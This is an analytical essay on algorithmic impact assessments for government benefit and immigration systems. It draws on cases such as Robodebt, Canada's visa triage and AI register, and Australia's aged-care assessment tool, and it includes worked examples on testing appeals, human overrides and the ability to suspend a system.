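The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* from the premise that an assessment depends on knowledge only the organisation building the system has. A regulator therefore needs that organisation's cooperation, and the organisation interprets the duty to assess in light of its own aims, such as avoiding liability. Selbst wrote mainly about companies, which also have profits to protect. A benefits agency has no profits, but a savings target can similarly affect what its staff choose to investigate and record.

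Selbst still favours AIAs. He expects them to change how organisations design systems only slowly, but thinks the documents they produce can help regulators learn. Robodebt gives this argument some support, because the Commission reconstructed events largely from emails and briefs. It also shows the limits of relying on records, because officials from the two departments discussed the plan at several meetings in October 2014 and took no minutes.

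Metcalf and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that impacts differ from harms because people tend to count what their organisation can understand and manage. The Ombudsman's conclusion about Robodebt closely matches this. He considered a debt accurate if the system had correctly applied its rules to the information it held. By that measure, the $5,850 debt of the woman in the example above is accurate, but she is harmed because she has to pay money she does not owe.

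This is a reason to choose measures carefully, not to give up measuring. Comparing the system's decisions with those caseworkers made independently would have found the false debts. But someone has to insist on that test over an easier one, and the agency has little reason to.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (Moss and colleagues) examines who the assessor answers to. It describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. An agency that fills in its own form and posts it online may not have such a forum, even if people read the form. For most of the time Robodebt operated, the forums that could review it had too little power. The tribunal could cancel a single debt, and the Ombudsman could recommend changes to the whole scheme but not order them. The Federal Court could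 rule on the method, but only once someone with a debt had brought a case and kept it going.

### Canada's visa triage

These critiques are mostly theoretical. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares an assessment with the experience of the people it concerns. The paper examines a model that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which visitors need. It sets the system's published AIA and peer review alongside applicants' discussions on Reddit.

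The official documents are reassuring. The department rated the system at Level II and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The model sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible in routine cases, but it cannot refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application. The peer reviewers, from Canada's National Research Council, praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree that people can read as a series of simple questions. The reviewers recommended experiments with more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

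The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums in September 2025. Software grouped them into 42 topics, of which three dealt specifically with these visas. Those three held about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, and the researchers analysed them closely. They describe three differences between the official account and the applicants' experience:

- Access to the reasons. Reviewers could follow the model, but applicants could not see how the department had judged them. One post describes a man refused a transit visa for a four-hour stopover because his funds were insufficient, although he had reported C$1,500 for it. People tried to work out the threshold by comparing cases.
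- The country they apply from. The documents describe one uniform procedure. Applicants asked each other whether nationality, or already having a US visa, would speed things up.
- Time. The assessment treats a refusal as reversible. Applicants wrote about weddings, job offers and a baby due in November, for which a visa that arrives a year later is of no use.

The Reddit posts came from people who chose to write them, deleted posts are missing, and Das and colleagues do not treat the rest as representative. The posters could not know what the model had done with their applications. Officers had written the refusals, and the number of applications could have caused the delays. Das and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the published assessment left these applicants without the means to understand a decision, but no evidence that the triage made decisions worse. The triage may have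 shortened the wait for people with routine applications.

One safeguard in the assessment is that officers do not see the model's rules or its analysis of an application, so that these cannot influence them. This probably protects their judgement, but it also means they cannot tell an applicant why the model treated the case as complex.

### Canada's AI register

The department's documents are at least public. For many other federal systems, people have only a register entry. The government released its first AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They counted the answers in fields such as users and suppliers, and coded the descriptions for what each system does, how the organisation runs it and how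 much it leaves to staff judgement. They also treated omissions from the entries as findings.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. About 21% use personal information, and another 24% do not specify their data. The descriptions focus on technical functions and time saved, and rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, how often it is wrong or how they check its results. A name-matching tool at the border agency draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry has almost no information on how officers interpret a match. Das and colleagues also found few signs of completed AIAs. They cite another count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools, about 12, had a published assessment.

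The study covers only what departments wrote, so a safeguard missing from an entry may still exist in practice. One researcher did the first round of coding, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often its members agreed. The conclusion is also too broad, because many of the tools in the register translate text or search legal databases and make no decisions about people that could be contested. It applies fully to the systems that shape decisions about individuals, but the study doesn't count them.

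### Where the missing questions come from

A claimant needs more than a description of the system. *Between Niti and Nyaya* distinguishes a duty placed on an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people who may be affected, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency there forgets to send the notice, it has failed in a duty, but the affected person cannot use the framework to enforce it. The paper proposes four questions about any rule or policy: who it affects, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. Robodebt did well on complaints, since people could go to the tribunal, but poorly on correction, because those with authority over the method had only to give the tribunal's decisions due regard.

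Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a fuller list. The paper takes six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and applies them to the governance of AI. Legitimacy, accountability and subsidiarity, which means deciding things at the lowest effective level, are three of them. The other three are closest to what the standard measures leave out:

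| Requirement | Rost's test | Version for a benefits agency | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Outside bodies have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system | Who can order a change to the software, and must the agency comply? | Court cases ended averaging after about four years |
| Non-domination | Affected people can challenge, review and override decisions | Can a claimant get a wrong decision changed, and does the cause get fixed? | The tribunal cancelled individual debts |
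| Institutional resilience | The arrangement has backups and does not fail all at once under stress | Do correct payments continue if the software stops? | The online service failed and the department had to bring in temporary staff |

The benefits versions are adaptations, because none of Rost's six cases is a benefits system. The closest case is the use of risk scores in American criminal sentencing. Rost rates it "adequate" on corrigibility, since courts and states have restricted or withdrawn such tools, but "strained" on non-domination, since defendants cannot inspect the algorithm or contest its inputs. The questions are more useful to an assessor than the ratings, because one person made all the ratings and Rost presents the patterns across cases as hypotheses.

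Rost argues that compulsory disclosure and a structured right to contest would deal with most of the problem for tools this simple. Robodebt suggests that the right to contest has to cover the method as well as individual decisions. Averaging is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and the tribunal members who rejected it understood it. Publishing their decisions would have put pressure on the government, but the department could still have kept treating each one as a single case.

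### How much of this belongs in an AIA

Existing assessment tools already include some questions about the institution. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a collection of questions for assessing AI risks, notes that the Canadian AIA and a framework from New South Wales include a few on contestability. The Canadian AIA also covers overrides and alternatives. However, a "yes" to such questions earns few points and needs little proof.

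An assessment can also lead to changes before launch, when they are cheapest. If Human Services had acted on its own 95% figure in 2014, there would have been no false debts to refund. But there is little direct evidence that AIAs have this effect. Amsterdam changed Smart Check in response to objections and ended it after poor pilot results, but the city was unusually willing to test its model and publish what it found. Its example is therefore weak evidence of how AIAs affect agencies that complete a form because they have to.

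A stronger objection is that courts, auditors and ombudsmen should judge institutions, because they are independent and some can compel evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. No assessment team inside an agency could do that, or credibly judge its own minister. However, the commission lists the tribunal and the Ombudsman among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". An assessor can find out before launch what the agency must do when one of these bodies finds a fault, without doing that body's work.

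For recourse, overrides and alternatives to the software, measuring impacts and examining the institution differ in the evidence they require and the weight they give it. An assessor can keep the existing questions, ask for figures instead of a "yes", and treat a bad answer as a reason not to launch. The two approaches differ much more on warnings that arrive after launch. Measuring the system cannot establish what officials will do when a tribunal rejects the system's method, and an appeal process can work well for everyone who uses it while the method stays the same.

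An assessor can at least check whether anyone has to respond. The invented agency could require a named official to review the software by a fixed deadline after ten successful appeals on the same ground. If half of its 350 successful appeals a year came from the one badly coded rule, the official would have to start the review about three weeks after the first one.

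## How to test whether decisions can be contested and overruled

An agency can learn from successful appeals only if people manage to bring them. An assessor can test whether people can appeal by following one applicant's case from the refusal letter to the final outcome and asking the agency for evidence that each step works.

Suppose Dana, a cleaner, applies to the invented agency for a benefit with an income limit of $1,500 a month. She earns $1,200 a month, but her employer paid her nothing in April and $2,400 in May to catch up. The law counts wages in the month when someone earns them, but the software counts them in the month when the employer pays them, so it refuses her. This badly coded rule causes half of the agency's 3,500 wrongful refusals a year, so it also affects 1,749 other entitled people.

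| Test | Evidence to demand | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the agency used a system | The letters it actually sends | Dana thinks a caseworker weighed her case |
| Usable reasons | Applicants read the letter and explain how they would reply | "Your income is above the limit", with no figure |
| Access to the data and the rule | Past requests for files, with dates | The file arrives after the appeal deadline |
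| A reviewer with power to change the result | Written authority, and cases in which reviewers used it | The reviewer runs the same software again |
| A remedy in time, with payment meanwhile | Time from appeal to payment, including the slowest cases | Dana wins after losing her flat |
| Correction of similar cases | Software changes and back payments that followed from an appeal | The agency pays Dana and refuses the next person |

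### What the refusal letter has to contain

If Dana believes a caseworker weighed her circumstances, she may see the refusal as a judgement and never look for a mistake in a record. The refusal letter should therefore tell her that software made the decision. A notice on the agency's website is not enough, because she has no reason to look for it.

The reasons have to be specific enough for Dana to check. A useful letter would state that the agency counted $2,400 for May, that the figure came from her employer's tax return, and that the limit is $1,500. She would see the problem at once. She would also need to know what evidence could change the result, in this case her payslips for April and May.

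An assessor can test the letter by showing it to about twenty people who have claimed benefits and asking what they would send in reply. If most of them cannot name the payslips, the reasons are not clear enough. If the decision relies on a statistical model, giving the applicant only a score is no more useful than refusing her without reasons. She needs the main facts behind the score so that she can dispute any that are wrong.

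### Access to the data and the rule

The $2,400 figure is accurate, so Dana will find nothing wrong if she sees only her record. She also needs to see the rule the software applied to it.

A visa case in Australia involved the same combination. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* describes Mr D, who held a bridging visa, which lets someone stay in the country while the government considers an application. A tribunal had found that it had no jurisdiction over his application for protection because it had already gone back to the Department of Home Affairs for reconsideration. Officials recorded the finding but left out the reason, and the entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his visa in October 2023. Someone who checked the entry against the tribunal's finding could have judged it correct. To see the mistake, they would have needed to know the missing reason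 and what the entry would trigger.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after it cut many of their care budgets and sent notices that did not explain why. Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, also pays for care at home, and Idaho set these budgets with a formula that it at first called a trade secret. The lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, and the plaintiffs' side then learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. In 2016, a federal court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

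Nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care people received until 2016, when the state introduced an algorithm that sorted people into tiers. Many then received fewer hours. Litigation by the state's legal aid organisation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes wrongly. But in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order against the tool because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change, so the court did not have to decide whether the formula was accurate.

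In both states, people found the faults only after lawyers and experts had examined the formula or the code, and an individual appeal rarely includes such an examination. Before launch, an assessor should ask for a demonstration in which an outside expert tries to reproduce the decisions on ten applicants by hand, using the published rules and the applicants' own data. If the expert can't, Dana's adviser won't be able to either. If a supplier contract lets the company withhold the formula, the system fails the test and no demonstration is needed.

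Court victories are a poor measure of how often disclosure leads to a remedy. Lawyers pick strong cases, agencies settle those they expect to lose, and people who never learn that a formula exists don't sue over it. Comparisons across known disputes, such as the thirty cases in *Beyond Explanation*, require the same caution. Access to evidence may help people win, but a case with strong evidence of harm is also more likely to attract lawyers who can obtain the formula.

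### Rights to an explanation in the EU

European law gives people some of this access without a lawsuit. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask an organisation that used the output of most types of high-risk AI system to make a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to benefits from December 2027.

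Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, so Dana would still need to appeal under national law. It also applies only to AI as the Act defines it, and the agency's software just executes rules that people wrote.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could help her more, because it covers automated decisions whatever the technology. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A national law can authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards. These should include human intervention and a chance to challenge the decision, according to the regulation's non-binding introduction.

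Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore cannot assume that having an official sign off each result avoids Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula does not count as one. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

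To meet the test in full, an agency must provide both the plain explanation that a claimant like Dana needs and the formula that the expert helping her needs.

### Who can change the result, and how soon

Dana sends her payslips and asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the $2,400 matches the tax record and confirms the refusal. The review cannot help her because the reviewer is allowed to correct only the data, and the fault is in the rule.

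The assessor should read the reviewers' written authority and then look for cases in which they used it. Before launch there are no such cases, so the agency can run a mock appeal with Dana's facts. The reviewer should be able to consider evidence that the software did not use, decide that the software's rule conflicts with the law, and get a payment issued. If the payment system rejects any amount that the eligibility software did not produce, the reviewer cannot overrule the software, even with written authority to do so.

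Dana also has to pay rent while she waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. That ruling doesn't cover Dana, because she is a new applicant and has no payments to continue. She would need a rule that allows provisional payments during an appeal.

Such a rule costs money because some people who appeal are not entitled to payment. On the figures below, two in three provisional payments at the invented agency would go to people who were correctly refused. The agency could limit provisional payments to people in hardship, or to appeals that identify a specific error and attach evidence. It should set the rule before launch, when it can estimate the cost calmly.

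### What appeals can correct

Suppose 20% of the agency's wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 5% of those it rightly refused. As before, 350 entitled people win.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 3,500 | 28,500 | 32,000 |
| Appeals | 700 | 1,425 | 2,125 |
| Successful appeals | 350 | 0 | 350 |

At six hours each, 2,125 appeals take 12,750 hours. A reviewer who spends 30 hours a week on cases and takes no holidays has 1,560 hours a year for them, so the agency needs about eight reviewers. It has twelve caseworkers for all its work. If it can spare only four, they will decide 1,040 appeals in a year and leave 1,085 undecided. Someone who appeals at the end of the first year would wait about a year for a decision.

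Only 16% of appeals succeeded, but half of the entitled people who appealed lost, so a minister would be wrong to take the low success rate as proof that the system works. To find these people, the assessor should have independent staff decide a sample of the failed appeals again.

Better reviewers would help those 350 people but not the 2,800 wrongly refused people who never appeal. If all 3,500 appealed, the agency would receive 4,925 appeals and need about 19 reviewers. Appeals alone therefore cannot correct a systematic error, because each person has to notice the mistake and each appeal takes six hours of staff time, even though the same fault may be in hundreds of files.

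An agency can save staff time by using a successful appeal to find similar cases, instead of waiting for each person to appeal. When Dana wins, staff should correct the coded rule and search past refusals for applicants whose monthly income went over the limit only because of a late payment. Reopening all 1,750 cases at 45 minutes each would take about 1,313 hours, compared with 10,500 hours if the same people appealed. The search works only if the software records which rule, and which version of it, produced each refusal, so the assessor should ask the agency to run such a search on test data.

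The agency should also contact the people it finds, because waiting for them to claim repeats the original problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) reports that four Australian agencies under investigation were not proactively correcting large-scale errors and had no easy claims process. Robodebt's tribunal decisions had likewise helped only the people who appealed.

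### Whether officials can overrule the system

A caseworker who caught the mistake before the letter went out could override the decision and spare Dana the appeal. To do that, the caseworker would need permission, time, information, a way to log the change and no reason to avoid making it.

An official can overrule an automated decision only if both the law and the software allow it. In 2022, Australia changed the law to give officials more discretion over whether to cut off payments under its Targeted Compliance Framework, which can stop the benefits of jobseekers who miss required activities. But nobody updated the largely automated system to let officials use that discretion, and it wrongly froze payments for over two years, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*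 investigated why the department that had developed the change did not carry it into its own policies and processes. An assessor could have found the gap by sitting beside an official and asking to see a cancellation overruled.

Time is the main obstacle at the invented agency. Checking all 32,000 refusals at 45 minutes each would take 24,000 hours a year, and the twelve caseworkers have at most 18,720 hours for all their work. They could still check the refusals most likely to be wrong, such as those where income jumped in a single month.

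A caseworker can catch the mistake only if they see April's zero income as well as "income May: $2,400". Seeing the software's answer first may still sway them, so the agency should keep having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing that answer.

A log should record who overruled the result, why, and whether a later check or appeal confirmed the change. Twenty overrides that mention late wages would reveal Dana's rule before any appeal did.

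Staff incentives to agree with the system can be hard to see in documents. If agreeing takes one click but overriding requires a written justification and a manager's signature, staff with a target of forty cases a day will tend to agree. They may also expect to be blamed for a mistaken override but not for accepting the system's decision. The assessor should time both actions, read the performance targets and talk to caseworkers without their managers present.

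Agencies often report how frequently staff agree with a system. This agreement rate can reveal a problem, but it can't establish that oversight works. In the invented agency, 10.9% of refusals are wrong, so perfect reviewers would overturn 10.9%. If caseworkers overturned only 2%, or 640 refusals, at least 2,860 wrongful refusals would stand.

Caseworkers can overturn 11% of refusals, a rate that looks ideal, and still add more errors than they correct. Suppose an assessor gives them 100 refusals with known answers, and they overturn 10 of the 50 wrong ones and 5 of the 50 right ones. At those rates, they would correct 700 wrongful refusals over the year but create 2,850 wrongful approvals. They would overturn 3,550 refusals, or 11%, and the number of wrong decisions would rise from 5,000 to 7,150. An audit therefore needs cases with known answers, and it should report separately how many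 errors staff catch and how many they add.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because the promise of a human check makes it seem acceptable to use a system that nobody would trust by itself. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the caseworker instead of those who chose the system.

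Experiments support the claim about ability. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked people online to predict which criminal defendants would break the conditions of their release before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone. They could not judge how accurate the algorithm was, and it influenced their predictions differently for Black and white defendants. However, the participants were members of the public who read only short descriptions of the defendants and had only a bonus for accurate predictions at stake.

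*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, although they did not know about the fault. Unlike online participants, they had other information about each family. Oversight seems to work better when officials have their own evidence, so the assessor has to test oversight in the agency where it will operate.

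*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the legitimising effect. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a secret commercial formula when sentencing, partly because they kept the discretion to disagree with it. The court required a written warning about the score's limits, but did not require evidence that judges could use the warning to spot a bad score. Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV has a similar weakness if the human has only 11 minutes per application.

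Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its officials can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review the justification and decide whether the agency may proceed. The audit with known answers would supply part of the evidence about oversight. If caseworkers catch only one wrongful refusal in five, the agency should not cite their presence as a safeguard.

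An agency can accept his argument and refuse to count oversight as a reason to trust a tool, while still letting staff override the mistakes they notice. Australia's home-care programme removed staff's ability to make those corrections.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Since November 2025, the two algorithms behind the Integrated Assessment Tool have determined funding and priority in Support at Home, with no override. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. The lack of an override was deliberate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email from 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, with the subject "Dot points on override". Hindustan Times reports that the government went against expert advice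 when it removed the power to override the algorithms.

The department argues that funding is limited and that standard results share it out consistently. This argument has some force, because assessors differ, and those who can overrule a result may do so more often for people who argue well. But a fixed formula only gives consistent results if the answers going into it are consistent. The Council of Elders (2026), an official advisory body, noted in February that assessors' training varied, which led to differing assessments, and that assessors had limited access to clinical information. The questionnaire also combines 11 measuring tools, each with its own error rate. An assessor who sees that a result is wrong but is not allowed to change it also has a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right, which would damage the data the department needs to improve the formula.

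The reported number of requests for internal review is 834, in line with the 800 or so that Hindustan Times gave in April 2026. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports a nearly sixfold rise in requests and gives outcomes for 541 of them:

| Outcome of the review | Requests |
|---|---:|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
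| Person had no standing to ask | 102 |

Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. People with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, so this high share is not the tool's error rate. Nearly as many people withdrew as received a ruling. They might have obtained a fresh assessment, given up or died, and an assessor should find out why they withdrew. The figures also don't show whether reviewers replaced the algorithm's result or corrected an answer and ran it again. Only replacing the result would help someone like Dana, whose data are correct.

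A correction can be worth much less if it comes late. Social Mag describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. The system gave her a priority that meant waiting ten to eleven months.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's response

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report with ten recommendations. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes his view that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had designed, and may still not understand them.

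Several findings correspond to the tests applied to Dana's case. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that no public explanation adequately described how answers turn into results. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Social Mag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults, which means it failed to apply lessons from one case to others.

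UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports, citing The Guardian, that the department had also not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This somewhat weakens the argument for an immediate override, because an override depends on the assessor's judgement. It is a reason to check assessors' qualifications and log their overrides.

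In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The trial described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial* (2023) ran from April to July 2023. Assessors lost the power to overrule the result more than two years later, so the trial could not have tested that change.

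The Ombudsman's evidence is strong on explanation, oversight and the law, but he did not test whether the results were clinically right or how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that many outcomes were inappropriate, but the tool's accuracy remains unknown. The department published information on the funding algorithm on 6 October, and it is not yet clear whether outside experts can use it to reproduce results.

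His main recommendation is to change the law so that the officials who decide on assessments can substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority rules should report in the first half of that year.

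### The override bill

The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore overrides. Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced it, and the Greens and independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. It would let assessors change a result when their clinical judgement indicates it is wrong. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a reassessment.

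The governing Labor party opposed the bill. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a separate government mechanism the same day. The two plans differ in who decides and in how many cases. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, welcomed planned legislation for human intervention where a result is "clearly incorrect", but the Greens objected in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* that it would reach only "outlier" cases. Under the government's procedure, assessors refer a decision to the department instead of changing it themselves, and the Ombudsman doubted this would be enough.

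A central procedure could apply one standard nationwide and record every referral. But it could also create a queue, and an error of one funding level may not look exceptional even though it costs the person thousands of dollars a year. Craig Gear of the Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan a step in the right direction, but told Aged Care Insite that the appeal routes and the role of advocates still needed clarifying. The government had meanwhile exempted people with motor neurone disease and introduced a temporary double assessment. Ruston argued that these exceptions were an admission that the tool doesn't work.

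On 19 August, the Senate went further and passed a non-binding motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. The override bill still needs to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there. In a later interim report, a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Assessors therefore still cannot overrule the result.

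The dispute has spread to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians. People with Disability Australia's *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments* warned the government not to repeat the same mistakes there. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains a 2026 bill that proposes new rules for the scheme. For any clause that lets software make a decision, an assessor should check whether an official may replace that decision, on what grounds, and whether a tribunal can do the same. In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a common legal framework for automated decisions across the federal government. Without such a framework, the answers depend on each programme's law, so a disabled person of 64 in the NDIS and a frail person of 66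 in aged care could have quite different chances of getting the same mistake corrected.

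## How to test whether the system can be stopped

An override corrects one decision at a time, and officials can find similar cases only after someone has identified the fault. Until then, the system keeps making the same mistakes. The hypothetical agency's system wrongly refuses about 67 entitled people a week, so officials may need to suspend it while they look for the cause.

Whether an agency can stop the system depends on five conditions. One that meets only four may still be unable to stop it, so an assessor should ask for separate evidence of each condition.

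| Condition | Document or drill that would prove it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A named body with legal authority | A signed order naming the office, its deputy and what they may suspend | Staff pass the question upwards and nobody answers |
| A trigger set in advance | A written threshold, with the result of the latest check against it | Officials debate what counts as serious while refusals continue |
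| Technical means to suspend all or part of the system | A timed switch-off that includes letters and payments already in the queue | The software stops but the refusal letters still go out |
| A working fallback | A week of real claims that staff decide without the software | Staff can't open the files or issue a payment |
| A way to find and repair past decisions | A search for a planted error, followed through to payment | The agency knows the fault but not whom it affected |

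### Authority, triggers and the switch

Someone should have the power to suspend the whole method, a power that the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals lacked. The head of the agency knows the system best and can act fastest, but may also have promised savings from it, so it is safer if an outside body can order a suspension when the agency refuses. An assessor can test the arrangement by telephoning on a Friday evening to ask who would sign a suspension order that night and whether staff can reach that person.

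Without a trigger, officials can always wait for more evidence, as they did with Robodebt for almost three years after the public warnings. Suppose the invented agency has staff independently decide a sample containing 400 entitled applicants each quarter. It suspends refusals if the system wrongly refused 32 or more of them (8%). If the true rate of wrongful refusals is still 5%, chance will set off the trigger in fewer than one check in a hundred. If the rate has risen to 10%, a check will catch it about nine times in ten. But to find 400 entitled applicants, staff have to decide about 571 applications, which takes all twelve caseworkers more than a week.

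Some events should trigger a suspension without any sampling, such as a court ruling against the method or a new law that the software cannot apply. The agency can also set a four-week deadline for its review of repeated successful appeals. If the review has not explained the fault by then, refusals on the contested ground stop unless a named official signs and publishes reasons for continuing them.

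The switch should let staff turn off one rule, or all refusals, while the rest of the system keeps working. In a drill, the assessor should follow a few test claims beyond the software, because a refusal may already have reached the printing contractor, the payment system or another agency that relies on it.

To test the repair process, one team can plant a fault in a copy of last year's cases and ask another team to find everyone it affected. The longer a real fault goes undiscovered, the more cases the agency has to repair. The rule that refused Dana, the cleaner whose wages arrived late, wrongly refuses 1,750 people a year. If the agency discovers the fault after 18 months, it has 2,625 cases to reopen. At 45 minutes each, this would take all twelve caseworkers five and a half weeks, while they also had to run the fallback.

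### The invented agency's fallback

The agency receives 100,000 applications a year, or about 1,923 a week. Deciding them manually takes 45 minutes each, or about 1,442 hours a week. Each caseworker has 30 hours a week for cases, so the agency needs about 48 caseworkers to decide every application manually. The twelve who remain can decide 480 a week, so the backlog grows by about 1,443 applications a week.

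| Weeks after a full stop | Applications waiting | Entitled people among them | Time to clear at 480 a week |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,443 | 1,010 | 3 weeks |
| 4 | 5,772 | 4,041 | 12 weeks |
| 12 | 17,317 | 12,122 | 36 weeks |

These figures assume that the caseworkers do nothing but decide applications. If four are handling appeals, the other eight decide 320 applications a week, and more than 19,000 are waiting after twelve weeks.

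Over the same twelve weeks, the software would have wrongly refused about 808 entitled people. Stopping it completely would spare them but leave about 12,100 entitled people waiting for a decision. The harms differ because an unchallenged refusal, unlike a delay, may be permanent. Even so, a minister with full legal authority to stop the system would probably leave it running, because the agency lost the practical means of stopping it when it reduced its staff.

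Recruiting 36 more caseworkers would close the gap too late. If recruits need twelve weeks of training, the backlog passes 17,000 before the first of them decides a claim. An agreement with another department is better evidence of a fallback, if it names the staff and they have practised on the agency's files. Cutting each check to 15 minutes would also help, because the twelve caseworkers could decide 1,440 applications a week and the backlog would grow by 483 a week instead of 1,443. But caseworkers would make more mistakes, so the agency should test the shorter procedure before relying on it.

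### Stopping without cutting people off

Officials can reasonably object that stopping an eligibility system harms the people it serves. On the figures above, a full stop does harm them. But an agency can often suspend the harmful part and keep the rest:

| What the invented agency suspends | Manual decisions a week | Caseworkers needed | Backlog after 12 weeks with 12 caseworkers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
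| The whole system | 1,923 | 48 | 17,317 |
| All refusals | 615 | 16 | 1,625 |
| Refusals caused by late wages | 34 | 1 | None |

If the agency suspends all automated refusals, the software continues to approve claims, and caseworkers decide the 615 a week that it would have refused. Four extra caseworkers could keep up with these claims. Without them, 1,625 people would be waiting after twelve weeks, but only about 178 of them would be entitled, compared with 12,122 entitled people waiting after a full stop. However, the software would still wrongly approve 1,500 claims a year.

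The option in the last row costs even less, but it requires the agency to know the cause of the errors and identify the affected claims. It therefore suits the period between finding a fault and fixing it. Suspending all refusals suits the earlier period, when officials know only that too many refusals are wrong.

A partial stop does not work for every fault. If the system uses data unlawfully, for example, its approvals rely on the same data as its refusals, and only a full stop ends the breach. The agency then needs a way to pay people who are waiting. Provisional payments make more sense here than during appeals, because 70% of the people in the queue are entitled. The agency could pay everyone who declares an income below the limit and check the claims later.

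If the software was about to cut or end someone's existing benefit, the agency should keep paying the previous amount until a caseworker has decided the case. The agency should also decide beforehand whether it will recover any overpayment. If it does, claimants bear the cost of a suspension caused by the agency's own fault.

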